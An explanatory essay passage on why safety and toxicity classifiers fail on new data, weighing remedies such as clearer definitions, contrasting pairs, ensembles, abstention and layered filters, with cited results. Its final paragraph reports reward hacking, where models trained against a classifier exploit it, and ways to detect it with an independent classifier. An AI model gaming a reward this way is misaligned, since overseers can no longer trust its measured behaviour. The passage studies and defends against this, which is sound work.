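A team whose classifier fails on new data could collect more examples, rewrite its policy or train an ensemble. Each can waste money if it addresses the wrong cause.

| Remedy | Classifier relies on surface cues | Datasets label different things | Training leaves the concept open |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied data | Helps if the cues differ between sources | Mixes incompatible standards | Helps if the new examples separate the candidate rules |
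| A different readout, such as asking the model directly | Helps if the model represents the harm | Leaves the choice of standard open | Substitutes the model's existing concept, which may not be the intended one |
| An explicit definition and new labels | Leaves the cues in place | Addresses the cause | Helps only if the labels include cases that separate the rules |
| Contrasting pairs | Breaks the link between cue and label | Requires a definition first | Addresses the cause |
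| An ensemble | Does little if every member learns the same cue | Averages standards that nobody chose | Helps where members differ |
| Abstaining when members disagree | Misses the errors they share | Passes the dispute to a reviewer who also needs a standard | Catches some of the arbitrary verdicts |

If the labels conflict, someone has to choose a definition, which engineering can't do for them. In the image test, the same picture is safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so a guard can't be right until its operator picks a policy. It also matters who chooses, because a company can legitimately decide what its own chatbot will say, but a filter on training data affects everyone who later uses the model. Stranisci and colleagues argue that developers should consult the groups the text is about. The definition may also need to vary with the use. For example, a history of racist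 propaganda belongs in the training data even if a guard should stop a chatbot from producing such propaganda on request.

Defining a harm carefully does not stop a classifier from relying on cues that happen to accompany it. Even if tweets about football commentators are labelled under a careful policy, the word "football" can remain a sign of sexism in the data. To correct this, a team needs examples in which the cue appears without the harm. If the language model already represents the harm, a different way of extracting that information may take less work, since some models recognised malicious requests when asked directly even though probes on the same models had missed most of them.

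Two of the explanations give good reason to train on contrasting pairs, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. When Piao and colleagues trained their guard on edited pairs of images, its score across the five policies rose from 45.6 to 49.4. The general model, with no training as a guard, had scored 48.7. Training on pairs therefore recovered what the model had lost from training on ordinary labels, but added little beyond that.

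Abstention, or sending uncertain cases to a person, depends on the classifier's uncertainty being high where it is likely to be wrong. The retrained toxicity classifiers shared most of their errors. On the dataset where they did worst, sending a person every post on which two of them disagreed would have lowered the error rate on the remaining posts only from about 42% to 41%. A language model's stated confidence is no safer a way to choose which cases to send, since it barely changed when researchers gave models the wrong definition. An ensemble that includes different pretrained models should do better, though its members can still learn the same bias from the labels.

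Another option is to split up the task. Mo and colleagues built a system in which one model decides which of five areas of harm a conversation might involve and passes it to a specialist for each. On the two new sources, its category score was about 30 to 31, which is still poor and only slightly better than the 28.9 of the best single guard. The design does make it easier to add a new harm without retraining the rest.

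### Imperfect classifiers as one layer among several

A classifier that misses half of the violations still stops the other half, and people can't read everything that a large service handles. A classifier can therefore be worth using even if it hasn't learned the right concept, but it must prevent more harm than its false alarms cause, and something else must catch part of what it misses.

Welbl and colleagues provide some evidence for combining safeguards. When they sampled 25 continuations of each toxic prompt, their unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of prompts. Filtering the training data at the strictest setting lowered that to 41%, filtering only the outputs lowered it to 31%, and doing both lowered it to 8%. Adding a third method, steering the model's activations with PPLM, left it at 8%. These figures overstate the benefit of the combination, because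 Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the outputs. The team used a separate BERT classifier as the output filter so that Perspective would not both filter and score the outputs.

Adding layers also adds false alarms. Two independent classifiers that each block 5% of harmless text together block almost 10%. If both tend to wrongly flag the same dialect or identity terms, one group of people is affected most by both, first when the filter removes text about them and again when the guard blocks what they write. Deciding whether another layer is worth having should therefore include measuring false alarms separately for each group.

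The best second classifier makes different mistakes from the first, and teams can measure this before buying it. In the audit of web sentences, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly closely (kappa of 0.60), while Llama Guard 3 agreed less with each of them (0.30 to 0.34). Pairing Qwen3Guard with Llama Guard 3 would add more coverage than pairing it with MD-Judge, but much of the added coverage would be for privacy and copyright, which an operator worried about hate speech may not need.

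Classifiers are safest in roles where nothing optimises against them. A classifier that sorts reports for human reviewers makes mistakes at roughly the rate that a good test on similar data would predict, but that prediction may not hold when the same classifier is used as a reward. A developer who trains against a classifier should check the result with a second classifier that was not used in that training and that learned from different data. Eisenstein and colleagues detected less reward hacking when they judged their trained models with a larger reward model that had learned from the same preferences than when they used PaLM 2, a general model that had not seen those preferences.
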